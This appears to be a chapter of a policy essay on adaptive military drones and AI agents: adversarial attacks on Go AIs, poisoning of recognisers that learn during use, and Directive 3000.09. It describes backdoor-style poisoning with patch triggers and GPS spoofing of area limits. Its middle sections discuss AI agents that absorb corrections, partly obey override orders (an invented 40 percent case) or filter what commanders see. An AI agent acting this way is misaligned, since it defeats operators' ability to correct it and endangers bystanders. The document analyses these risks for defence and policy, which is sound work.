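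*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests three defences for the Go program KataGo. In the first, KataGo's own developers added hand-made ring positions to its training. In the second, the researchers trained an attacker and then a defender against it, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the third, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a transformer. All three defences failed against newly trained attackers.

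| Defence | Attack | Attacker's win rate | KataGo's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 97% | 4,096 |
| Training on ring positions | New attack that exploits needless sacrifices | 91% | 512 |
| More training on ring positions | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | Last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
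| Nine-round arms race | The same attacker | 4% | 4,096 |
| Transformer network | Retrained ring attack | 78% | 65,536 |

In one case, the original ring attack won no games against a program trained to resist it. The researchers then trained the attacker further, using 8 percent of the computing power that had gone into the defence, and the attacker won 92 percent of its games.

These results support half of step 3. A fixed defence against known tricks failed against the next trick, even in a program of superhuman strength. But every attacker trained against a frozen copy that it could query without limit. An enemy with a captured drone computer can do the same until the drones' software changes, so frequent updates make this training less useful.

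The arms race also offers some encouragement to people who update weapons between missions. Given a moderate amount of search, each defender quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of games against the attacker it had trained on. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that blocking any one fixed attack takes little computing. A force that retrains after every new attack would therefore lose some engagements each time, but wouldn't fall steadily further behind.

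None of the Go programs learned during a game, so the experiments don't show that a program that did would have lost. Tseng and colleagues suggest that defences that update while the attacker is learning are a possible way forward. But their results give little reason for confidence that a drone could adapt during an attack. KataGo saw many examples of rings and never quite learned the general idea, which amateurs pick up easily. A small onboard computer that has seen one new decoy for three seconds has much less to learn from.

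### Whether retraining closes weaknesses or moves them

In the robot and Go experiments, the attackers found new ways to win, but some of those ways were more demanding. The Go attacker that won 81 percent of its games against a program using 512 search steps could hardly beat one using 4,096. Similarly, a drone is better if its enemies can no longer confuse it and have to physically block it instead.

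More recent work is also mixed. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Korkmaz in which changes to what agents observed while playing simple video games could fool even the most robust agents of the time. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) describes wind farm controllers trained against an adversary that falsified their sensor readings. When the controllers and the adversary learned together through self-play, the adversary came to dominate. Another training method produced a controller that, after eight rounds, had lost the ability to run the farm when nobody was attacking it.

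*AgilePE* (2026) trained simulated drones to chase and evade each other. Their strategies collapsed under plain self-play, but training against a pool of past opponents reduced forgetting. All the training took place before any flight.

Larger models also help, up to a point. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fitted the success rate of attacks on image-recognition models, in percent, as

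ASR = 141.18 − 13.39·log₁₀(x)

where x is the number of internal numbers, or parameters, in the model. Making a model ten times larger therefore cuts the success rate by about 13 percentage points. But the attacks in this average include random noise, geometric masks and ordinary image corruption. They say little about an enemy who computes a new pattern for each model, and a ten times larger model may not fit on a $300 drone.

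*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) examined spam classifiers, which are far removed from drones but faced a stronger attacker. The researchers kept training each model on attacks until no more than 10 percent succeeded. The number of training examples required fell with model size N as N^(−0.42), so a model ten times larger needed about 38 percent as many, although each round of training took more compute. When they trained the models against a weaker attack instead, no model of any size reached the target. An army that trains its recognisers only against its own crude imitations of enemy decoys could run into the same problem.

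Extra computing during use can also help, as it did in Go. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), it can make a model much more robust if the model is already trained to follow security rules, but better results on ordinary data don't guarantee better results under attack. Relying on extra computing favours weapons with powerful computers and enough time to use them, both of which a small drone lacks in its last 500 metres.

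### How a model learns during use

A recogniser trained on summer pictures may do badly in snow. *Test-time adaptation* tries to fix this while the model is working. The model receives a batch of new images without labels, adjusts its parameters, and then classifies the images. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, write the update as

θ_{t+1} = A(θ_t, X_t)

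where θ_t stands for the model's parameters at step t, X_t is the new batch, and A is the rule for changing the parameters.

Because no labels are available, the rule needs some other signal. One common choice is the model's own uncertainty, measured by its entropy,

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. If the model gives a snowy vehicle a 60 percent chance of being a tank and 40 percent of being a lorry, H is about 0.67. The rule nudges the parameters to lower H. At 90 percent and 10 percent, H is about 0.33.

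This often works, because a model that is mostly right benefits from becoming more confident. But the update rewards confidence without checking whether the answer is correct. H is just as low if the model ends up 90 percent sure that a tank is a lorry.

A simpler method changes only the averages that a network uses to rescale its internal signals, much as a camera adjusts its exposure. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) notes that this can bring substantial improvements with little extra computation. The method would suit a drone flying into fog or snow.

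### How an enemy can poison it

If a model learns from every image it receives, an enemy can influence it by supplying some of those images. Suppose a batch contains 200 images, and an internal signal averages 0 over the 190 ordinary ones. If the signal is 20 in each of the 10 images the enemy supplies, the batch average becomes 1. The network subtracts this average from the signal for every image, which changes the values passed to the rest of the network even for images the enemy never touched.

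In real attacks, the attacker computes the planted images so that the shift causes a particular mistake. *FedPoisonTTP* describes the Distribution Invading Attack, in which a small fraction of malicious examples in a batch can hijack both updates that lower entropy and updates that adjust averages. Nguyen and Nguyen made the attack harder to notice. Their planted images caused the model to misread objects that carried a certain mark, such as a small patch, about 90 percent of the time, while its other answers looked normal. The attacker needed a copy of the original model but didn't need to know how the model updated itself.

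The enemy might put printed panels along a likely approach route and the matching mark on its tanks. A drone that adapted on the way would arrive with a flaw its engineers had never seen, because it didn't exist at launch. A drone with a frozen recogniser could fly over the same panels unaffected. Adapting during use can therefore make a weapon less robust than not adapting.

These attacks may be much harder to carry out in the field. The researchers altered image files directly and assumed that the planted images and the victim's were in the same batch. An enemy has far less precise control over how a panel looks through haze from a moving drone, and printed patches have proved much weaker than digital ones. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that when the attacker faces realistic limits, models that update themselves are more robust than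 earlier work suggested.

How well defences against data poisoning work depends on how often the enemy can interfere. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) finds that a model learning from a long series of tasks can still reach the right answer by checking each task against the others if the enemy poisons a shrinking share of them, but an enemy at war would poison as many as it could. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) points out that most standard defences assume that only a small fraction of the training data is bad, an assumption that fails when a model learns one task at a time and the enemy controls that task.

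Fleet-wide retraining can also be poisoned, since an enemy can stage scenes for the other side's drones to film. But people label and clean the images before a model trains on them. That step is slow and expensive and delays updates, but it is also a safeguard that a weapon learning on its own lacks.

### The best case for onboard adaptation

The case for onboard adaptation is stronger for longer missions. A 24-minute drone flight is about 0.1 percent of a two-week countermeasure cycle, so the enemy will rarely come up with a new countermeasure between launch and impact. An undersea vehicle on a 60-day patrol could miss four such cycles. Radio barely penetrates seawater, and surfacing for an update might reveal the vehicle's position. Undersea countermeasures probably change more slowly than those used against drones in Ukraine, but the vehicle has time to learn, has room for a bigger computer,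 and often can't contact its operators.

A deep-strike drone falls in between. At 180 kilometres per hour, it needs about five and a half hours to fly 1,000 kilometres. It may meet unmapped jammers and air defences on the way, so it would benefit from planning a new route in flight. But if it is attacking a refinery, it doesn't need to change how it recognises one.

A swarm can adapt in a way that a single one-way drone can't, because later drones can use the results of earlier attacks. Suppose each of 30 drones carries the same three recognisers, and a new enemy countermeasure cuts the hit rate of two of them from 45 to 5 percent, but the attacker doesn't know which two. If each drone picks a recogniser at random, the swarm can expect 5.5 hits. If the first nine drones test each recogniser three times and the other 21 use the best one, the expected total rises to about 11, provided that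 the test identifies it correctly. About one time in six, the unaffected recogniser would miss in all three of its test attacks. The later drones also need some way to see what the earlier ones hit.

This doubles the number of hits, but the drones only choose from a list that engineers tested in advance. Open-ended adaptation becomes necessary only when nothing on the list works. The weapon then has to invent something, with little chance to test it first. A large AI model might work out a new tactic by reasoning about the situation, without changing any parameters. An enemy then couldn't poison its updates but could still deceive it. Of the missions considered here, a long undersea patrol suits such a model best.

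Kott made the strongest early argument for learning on board, but it concerned software that defends a vehicle's computers against malware. That software would have to learn for itself because jamming cuts it off from human experts, no soldier nearby has the skill to help, and the malware keeps changing. Kott also acknowledged that machines on a battlefield would have to learn from very few examples, mostly unlabelled and some planted by the enemy, which are the conditions in which poisoning is most dangerous.

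### What existing systems change in use

Several fielded systems already adjust themselves within narrow limits. An anti-jamming antenna like those expected on the Geran combines the signals from its elements so that noise from a jammer's direction cancels out. In principle, 20 elements can cancel up to 19 jammers. The antenna readjusts continually in flight and nobody can predict its exact settings, but it follows a fixed mathematical rule and does not affect what the drone attacks.

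The Aegis combat system on American warships can respond to threats automatically, but people decide how. Feldman and colleagues describe a board of officers and senior enlisted crew that reviews the coming mission before each deployment and prepares packages of automated behaviour, which the captain can activate at sea. The ship's response can therefore change with the situation, but only among options its crew has already examined.

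Research drones go somewhat further. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) proposes drones that switch in flight between control policies trained against different strengths of attack. *ARMOR* (2025) trains a controller in two stages to withstand physical attacks on the drone. A "teacher" first learns with information about the attack that a real drone wouldn't have, and a "student" then learns to do as well without it. The student performed about as well as the teacher in training, and the protection didn't make it fly worse when it wasn't under attack. In both designs, the drone does its learning before take-off.

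No public source on the Molniya, the V2U or Ukraine's terminal-guidance drones describes a recognition model that retrains itself in flight. Militaries may be keeping such a feature secret, but they also have a practical reason to leave it out. Gleave and colleagues note that engineers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that further training can't introduce new faults. Freezing the model has little downside for a cheap drone that flies for less than half an hour, since the next version may be only days or weeks away.

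## What adaptive agents do to human control

The case for a weapon that learns or plans for itself is clearest on long undersea patrols. Step 4 of the argument is that if militaries field adaptive agents, there and elsewhere, people will be less able to predict and correct what their weapons do.

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes six ways people could lose control of military agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Each comes from an ability that makes the agent useful. For example, an agent that can interpret instructions can also misread them, a risk that does not exist for a drone that only follows waypoints. Sahoo derives the six failures from how such agents work, not from accidents with fielded weapons.

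### Six ways to lose control

Testing before launch will miss some of these failures. Nobody can list every sequence of actions that a flexible agent might take, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. If an agent picks one of five actions at each of ten steps, it has about 9.8 million possible sequences. A simulator that ran one per second would need 113 days to run them all for a single scene. Testing a sample will probably reveal the common faults, but an enemy can search for the rare ones.

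The first failure Sahoo describes concerns how an agent interprets orders. Suppose a commander tells armed drones to "keep the crossing clear", meaning that they should report any vehicles. If the enemy plants a false report of an armoured assault, the agent may interpret the same words as an order to attack. The enemy can cause this without forging the order or breaching the communications link.

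Corrections can also fail, because an agent that plans will respond to one by making a new plan, which may satisfy the wording but change very little. A drone told to stay out of a village might fly along its edge and keep watching the same street. Sahoo calls this "correction absorption".

False beliefs make corrections less effective, because an agent may treat the operator's correction as just more evidence. Suppose a drone starts with even odds that a building is a command post. The enemy plants three false reports, and the drone treats each as four times likelier if the building is a command post than if it isn't, so the odds rise to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. The operator then says the reports are false, which the drone counts as ten-to-one evidence against a command post. The odds are still 6.4 to 1 in favour, a probability of 86 percent. If the software had recorded that all three reports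 came from one source and counted them once, the operator's message would have cut the probability to 29 percent. Sahoo recommends keeping such records and requiring the agent to obey an explicit override whatever its evidence, unless obeying would break a built-in safety limit.

An agent can also take a series of small steps that nobody can undo. Switching on a radar, moving a relay drone and sending coordinates to an artillery battery may each seem too minor to need approval, yet together they can start an attack that no person decided on.

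The operator's information about the agent also goes out of date. If a drone reports every 15 minutes and flies at 100 kilometres per hour, it can travel 25 kilometres between reports, and jamming lengthens that gap. Supervising more drones has a similar effect. *FleetScape* (2026) describes "fan-out", an estimate of how many drones one person can control, based on how long a drone can work and how much attention it needs. If each drone needs 15 seconds of attention per minute, one person can handle four. When drones need less attention, one person can supervise more of them but knows less about each.

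The sixth failure spreads through a group. When the enemy deceives one drone and it starts to behave oddly, its neighbours treat it as compromised and become more resistant to outside messages. This makes them look odd to the other drones, which react the same way. Each reaction may be sensible on its own, but the operator can lose control of the whole group. Sahoo proposes that drones report strange behaviour to a person instead of raising their own defences, though jamming could block those reports.

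Human subordinates also misread orders, believe false reports and surprise their commanders, so supporters of meaningful human command think armies could direct machines by stating the goal and setting limits. But copies of the same agent are more alike than soldiers are, so a false report that deceives one may deceive them all.

### When an order has 40 percent of its intended effect

Sahoo illustrates several of these failures with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes, the enemy introduces false sensor data pointing to a valuable target, and three drones accept it. Five minutes later, the commander orders the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply. The third, which has gathered more of the false evidence, acknowledges the order but moves only 40 percent of its sensor time away from the target area.

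Sahoo's "correction impact ratio" divides the change an order produces by the change the operator intended. Suppose the third drone had been spending 50 minutes of every hour on the false target. If the order should have freed all 50 minutes but freed only 20, the ratio is 20/50, or 0.4. The example illustrates how engineers could measure partial obedience, but it isn't evidence about real agents because Sahoo made up the mission and the number.

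The proposed alarm can also fail to go off when a drone ignores most of an order. In the example, Sahoo's scoring divides 0.4 by a target of 0.6 to get 0.67, but the commander's dashboard raises an alert for this measure only below 0.6. The system restricted the drones because another measure, which tracks the gap between the agent's beliefs and the commander's, had fallen to 0.58. If the drone had shared the commander's beliefs, the same score would have led only to closer monitoring.

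A ratio of 0.4 means something different for a weapon in its final dive than for a camera, because a camera can spend part of its time elsewhere, while a drone diving at a bus can only break off or continue.

In Sahoo's story, the commander resets the third drone's belief about the target, and its response to a later test order is 88 percent of what the commander intended. The reset requires a working link, so if the enemy had started jamming right after planting the data, the drone would have kept its false belief.

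### Agents that choose what the commander sees

Sahoo expects measurement and graduated restrictions to keep such agents governable, but doesn't guarantee it. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026), a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, thinks some of these agents can't be kept governable. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Davidovic is mainly concerned with the early steps, where an agent built on a language model combines sensor data and intelligence reports into a picture of the battlefield.

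In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander suspects that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and asks the agent, in ordinary language, to find out which. The agent searches the available sensor data, finds that three cameras recorded a little blue that matches the hostage's clothes, and identifies the most likely truck. Older software could not do this unless someone had programmed the goal in advance.

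The agent needs initiative and interpretation for this task, and both take decisions away from people. With initiative, the agent decides when it has enough evidence, when to send another sensor and when to ask a person. It might accept a less confident match because its memory records that tree shade once changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle. With interpretation, it decides what ambiguous reports mean and what the commander wanted. If the rules for consulting a person are also instructions to the language model, the agent interprets those too. Its actions move further from the original order as it draws on memory and breaks goals into smaller ones.

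Davidovic proposes a modest minimum standard, that human judgment must be part of the explanation of why a particular target was struck. Davidovic argues that when an agent has selected and interpreted the evidence, its choices explain the outcome better than the commander's approval does. These agents therefore can't meet the standard in lethal operations, at least for the foreseeable future.

The claim covers only some agents, chiefly those that combine data or manage a battle in lethal operations. Other uses of agents may be compatible with human control. Davidovic also says that human control can meaningfully reduce the safety risks of object recognition on one-way weapons. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia falls outside the main argument because people had set its destination and the objects it would look for.

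It is also unclear how far armies have gone with the agents Davidovic has in mind. Anduril's Lattice software combines data from thousands of sensors, but there is no public evidence that a language model runs it. The Pentagon has offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct groups of vehicles in plain language, and such software probably requires a language model.

Davidovic argues that the judgment people exercise when they design and test an agent is not enough, because an agent that keeps revising its plan puts too much distance between their intentions and the outcome. Davidovic also thinks the agent handles too much data for people to monitor it as it works. A second agent would have to do the monitoring, and people would be supervising that agent's work instead of the choice of target.

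The third objection is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent suspect because a police officer left out a video that proved the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission explains the mistake. War on the Rocks (2026) similarly warns that AI can narrow commanders' options before they know they have a choice.

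An army could check what its agent leaves out by having an officer inspect a random sample of the items it discarded. If 2 percent of all the discarded items should have been kept, an officer who inspects 50 has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. If only 0.2 percent should have been kept, the chance is under 10 percent. Audits can therefore reveal a careless agent, but they would probably miss a single important video that was wrongly discarded.

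Another reply is that engineers can enforce some rules in ordinary code, so the language model cannot reinterpret them. The code could, for example, require a person's approval whenever confidence is below 90 percent. Davidovic recommends using such components. They restore some control over initiative but less over interpretation, because the model may still produce the confidence figure.

The strength of the argument also depends on the purpose of human judgment. Who selected the evidence matters a great deal for holding someone responsible, but if the purpose is safety, an agent that makes fewer mistakes than human staff could be an improvement. In a US Air Force experiment called DASH-3, 97 percent of the attack plans from the best AI systems were viable, compared with 48 percent of those from human planners, according to Nellis Air Force Base. However, this compares the best AI systems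 with typical human performance, and some of the AI plans in the earlier DASH-2 experiment would not have worked.

Even if Davidovic's argument is right, it gives little support to the claim that countermeasures are to blame. Armies want these agents mainly to process more data than people can handle quickly, and would want them even without enemy jamming.

### How well people supervise military AI

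Critics often predict that people will approve whatever a machine recommends. Recent experiments have found both this kind of excessive trust, which psychologists call automation bias, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

The largest study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which used a replica of a real AI targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They tended to distrust the AI, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, but that this gap disappeared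 when they received more detailed information. Shereshevsky found no automation bias but warns against relying too much on one study.

*What Is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

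In the easier trials, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These rates include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, cadets were less than half as likely to be misled, with a predicted error rate of 8.3 percent compared with 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

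The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials, which probably overstates their distrust. Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they switched their answer, and the number of trials suggests that the figure includes cadets who had already answered correctly.

People can still die when operators distrust a system that is correct. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule requiring the machine to always defer to the operator would not have saved the passengers.

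*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people trusted a machine far too much. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then had to remember how one of the images had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from an initial 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed, only slightly better than guessing.

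Much of the contrast may arise because these participants had to rely on a brief memory, while the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. Those who gave in to the robot had also been less confident at the start. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes Australian experiments in which participants watched 20-second videos and chose whether to shoot. AI labels, correct or incorrect, made no significant difference to their accuracy, even when the researchers blurred the pictures. But some participants said they felt no urgency, and many stopped trusting the labels after noticing one mistake.

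If people defer more when they can't check for themselves, jamming could weaken supervision without cutting the link completely. An operator who receives a blurred still every few seconds is more like Holbrook's participants than like the cadets. No experiment described here tested this directly.

People may also supervise machines less well as the machines improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among users of civilian agents, who stop paying attention to the requests they approve. Cadets answering ten questions in a 12-minute survey have little time to develop this habit, so the survey may not detect it.

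Armies may also give people too much to supervise. In the DASH-2 experiment, AI tools produced ten attack plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three, according to Breaking Defense. An officer who spent two minutes on each AI plan would need 20 minutes to review all ten, longer than the staff took to write theirs. Shereshevsky imagines an AI system that generates 50 targets a day. If one officer needs 20 minutes to check each target, the checks take almost 17 hours. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also warns that people struggle to verify recommendations independently under time pressure.

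Changes in swarm size can also make supervision harder. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people to watch simulated swarms and report the colour of a drone that disappeared. Adding or removing two drones between trials hardly affected accuracy, but adding eight lowered it. An operator might face such a jump when jamming ends and a lost group reappears. The participants were civilians doing a simple task, so the results are weak evidence about trained operators with better displays.

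### Limits on a weapon that nobody can predict

A commander who can't predict a weapon's actions may still be able to limit the harm it can do. Five limits are especially useful, although an enemy can interfere with some of them.

| Limit | What it guarantees | Effect of jamming | Effect of false navigation signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | No strikes outside a chosen area, if the weapon knows its position | May leave the weapon unsure where it is | Can shift the area |
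| Duration | No strikes after a deadline | None, with an onboard clock | None, unless the clock uses satellite time |
| Target class | No strikes on objects that the recogniser labels as something else | None | None |
| Number of strikes | A maximum number of attacks | Can stop a group from sharing its count | None |
| Abort on lost contact | No strikes after the weapon detects that its link has failed | Makes the weapon abort | Can misdirect its return |

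These limits work only if the adaptive software cannot change them. Sahoo would enforce restrictions from outside the agent by removing its access to certain tools. In a weapon, a separate circuit could keep the warhead from arming unless all five checks passed. Five yes-or-no checks have only 32 combinations, so engineers can test every one, however many plans the agent might make. But the circuit still depends on the accuracy of its information about position, target and contact.

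Suppose a drone may attack only inside a square with sides of 4 kilometres, and false satellite signals make it calculate its position as 1 kilometre east of where it really is. The drone then searches a square 1 kilometre too far west, a quarter of which is outside the permitted area. It could attack a village there even though its software is applying the limit correctly.

Engineers can check satellite signals against camera or motion-sensor navigation and leave a safety margin. If they can prove that the position error never exceeds 400 metres, they can shrink the programmed square by 400 metres on each side. This restores the guarantee but leaves only 64 percent of the original area to search. If the drone can't keep its error within that margin, it has to stop attacking.

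**Duration.** A 20-minute deadline prevents a drone from attacking a bus that arrives after 21 minutes, but not one that arrives after 19. It also limits how far the drone can fly, without relying on navigation. At 100 kilometres per hour in still air, the drone can't get more than about 33 kilometres from its launch point. That circle covers almost 3,500 square kilometres, compared with 16 for the square, so a deadline is a poor substitute for a reliable area limit, though it would still stop the drone from reaching a city 60 kilometres away.

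If the drone's target class is limited to tanks, the limit protects a school bus as long as the recogniser doesn't classify it as a tank. Decoys and printed patterns can therefore defeat this limit without jamming. A weapon that retrains its recogniser in flight can also change which objects it classifies as tanks. Engineers could freeze the recogniser and let the weapon adapt only its route and tactics. Its owners would then know as much about its targeting errors as they do with a fixed weapon, though a new route might expose the recogniser to unfamiliar scenes.

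**Number of strikes.** A drone with four missiles and permission for one attack can make at most one fatal mistake before someone reviews what happened. The limit doesn't make the first strike any more likely to be correct. Drones in a group have to share a count, which jamming can prevent. In Sahoo's invented mission, each of eight drones has a budget of 5 points for irreversible actions, and the group has a budget of 25. If the drones lose contact and each uses its full budget, the total is 40. To guarantee the group limit without communication, the commander would have to give each drone no more than about 3.1 points.

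**Aborting on lost contact** by default prevents the long unsupervised attacks that worry critics most, but it also lets an enemy stop the weapon by jamming it. In the earlier example with 60 percent of flights jammed, aborting would reduce the army's hits from 42 to 24 per hundred drones. Sahoo calls a similar tactic "denial-of-governance", in which an enemy triggers safety restrictions to make agents less useful. Suggested defences include varying the thresholds for these restrictions and keeping them secret.

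Aborting must also be safe. A drone that flies home on false satellite signals may be captured by the enemy or crash in a town. A weapon could register forged messages as continued contact with its operator, so the link needs strong authentication.

A default with smaller drawbacks would let a drone finish an attack on a target its operator had already chosen, but forbid it to search for another. This would give up some hits and allow a few seconds in which the operator could not recall the drone, as terminal guidance already does.

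In these examples, false navigation data endangers bystanders more than jamming does. Jamming a weapon that aborts on lost contact prevents a hit on the enemy's vehicles, but false navigation data can shift the weapon's area limit and expose people the commander meant to protect. An army that cares about the limits it sets should therefore worry at least as much about keeping its weapons' navigation accurate as about maintaining communications with them.

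If limits of this kind are reliable, a commander could have nearly as much control over a weapon that adapts its route as over the SMArt 155 artillery munition. The commander wouldn't know how the weapon would reach its target, but would know where, when and how often it could strike, and what its recogniser would have to detect first. The same limits give much less control over Davidovic's data-combining agents. If such an agent points to the wrong truck, the strike can still be inside the permitted area, before the deadline and against the permitted class of target.

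## United States rules on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapon systems, already requires two of these limits. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match its commander's intentions. The directive is a good test of step 5, the claim that militaries will accept less controllable weapons regardless of their rules, because its drafters expected countermeasures such as jamming and decoys.

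### No ban and no required human in the loop

The directive does not ban any type of weapon, as Horowitz said when the Pentagon released the 2023 revision. He called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. It expanded the text from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews. Breaking Defense later reported that the revision set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

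The directive also does not require a human in the loop, and it sets out how to get an autonomous weapon approved. Officials sometimes describe it differently. In June 2026, a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." The official may have meant that a person always decides to launch the weapon, but if the weapon then finds its own targets, that person is out of the loop in the usual sense.

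The United States doesn't seem to have made much use of this freedom. In July 2026 Just Security knew of no reports that it had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, although the Pentagon had not directly denied doing so. Some projects could eventually produce one, including Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand over a wire, which probably includes attack drones controlled through an optical fibre. This exclusion makes sense because the pilot keeps full control. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. An AI agent that combines intelligence reports and selects a truck for a commander to hit could therefore fall outside the directive, even though it may replace more human judgment than a drone does.

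### Testing against an enemy who adapts

Before fielding a weapon, the Department of Defense must test it enough to be confident that it will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures." Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour that emerges from the software. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that the original directive, issued in 2012 before the war in Ukraine, already listed "communications degradation" as a cause of failure.

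Testers also have to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's algorithms with new data. After a change, they must retest the weapon to check that its safety features still work, using automated tools where feasible. The department therefore plans to keep up with countermeasures much as Ukraine's drone makers do, by having people update the software between missions. The directive doesn't forbid a weapon that revises its own recogniser in flight, but these rules would be hard to apply to one because nobody could test the revision before the next attack.

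### What happens when the link fails

United States rules require an autonomous weapon to break off an attack or request further input only if it can't complete the attack within its time, area and other limits. No clause requires it to stop because it has lost contact with its operator.

Suppose a drone has permission to attack tanks inside a 4-by-4-kilometre square for 20 minutes, and jamming cuts its link to its operator after 5 minutes. If the department has approved it as an autonomous weapon, it can keep searching for the other 15 minutes, but then it has to stop because it cannot receive an extension without the link. If it is only a semi-autonomous weapon, it can finish an attack on a tank that its operator had already selected but cannot look for another.

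An army might want a drone that its operator controls while the link works and that searches for targets by itself when the link fails. Under the directive, that drone is an autonomous weapon, however rarely it searches by itself, and it needs approval from senior officials. A drone that falls back on terminal guidance doesn't need this approval, so the rules favour terminal guidance over autonomous search as a response to jamming. Commanders can't avoid the review by switching on a search mode in the field, because the directive forbids such modifications without specific approval.

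### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

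Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against objects in "time-critical or saturation attacks"
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels against objects
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

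The exemption for defending bases and crews is based on the speed and number of attacks, not on jamming, but it requires an operator to supervise the weapon, and jamming can prevent that. A crew sitting next to its gun can still switch it off during jamming. But the directive also allows networked defence, with the weapon in one place and the base it protects in another. If the supervisor depends on a radio link to the weapon, jamming can end the supervision without ending the exemption.

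In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews at the request of any of the four reviewing officials. The directive doesn't define "urgent", limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to publish it. The weapon must still be tested and meet the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", but senior officials no longer have to verify either.

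### A recogniser retrained every three weeks

The directive requires a new review for a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ so substantially that it falls outside the original approval.

Suppose the department has approved a drone that searches for tanks in open country, and engineers retrain its recogniser every three weeks. The table gives a plausible reading of the clause for five situations.

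| What changes | New senior review? |
|---|---|
| Engineers add pictures of a new inflatable tank, and the approval already covered inflatable decoys | Probably not |
| The enemy starts using heated decoys, and engineers add a thermal camera and a new network | Probably |
| Engineers add lorries to the target class | Probably |
| Commanders want to use a new version in a city | Probably |
| The enemy finds a new trick, and nobody changes the drone | Apparently not |

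The last row shows a weakness in the rule. The clause covers modified versions, so updating a drone may trigger a review, but continuing to fly an unchanged drone that the enemy has learned to fool may not. The directive partly addresses this by requiring the services to monitor whether changes in a weapon's operating environment call for more testing.

Requiring a new review for every update would greatly reduce a drone's hit rate. The directive sets no deadline for reviews, so this example assumes that those for each update take 60 days in total. In the earlier model of update delays, a drone scored 42.7 hits per hundred when the enemy introduced a trick every 90 days and engineers needed a week to counter it. Adding 60 days of review would cut this to 22.7. If the enemy introduced a trick every 30 days, engineers would never catch up, and the drone would stay at 15.

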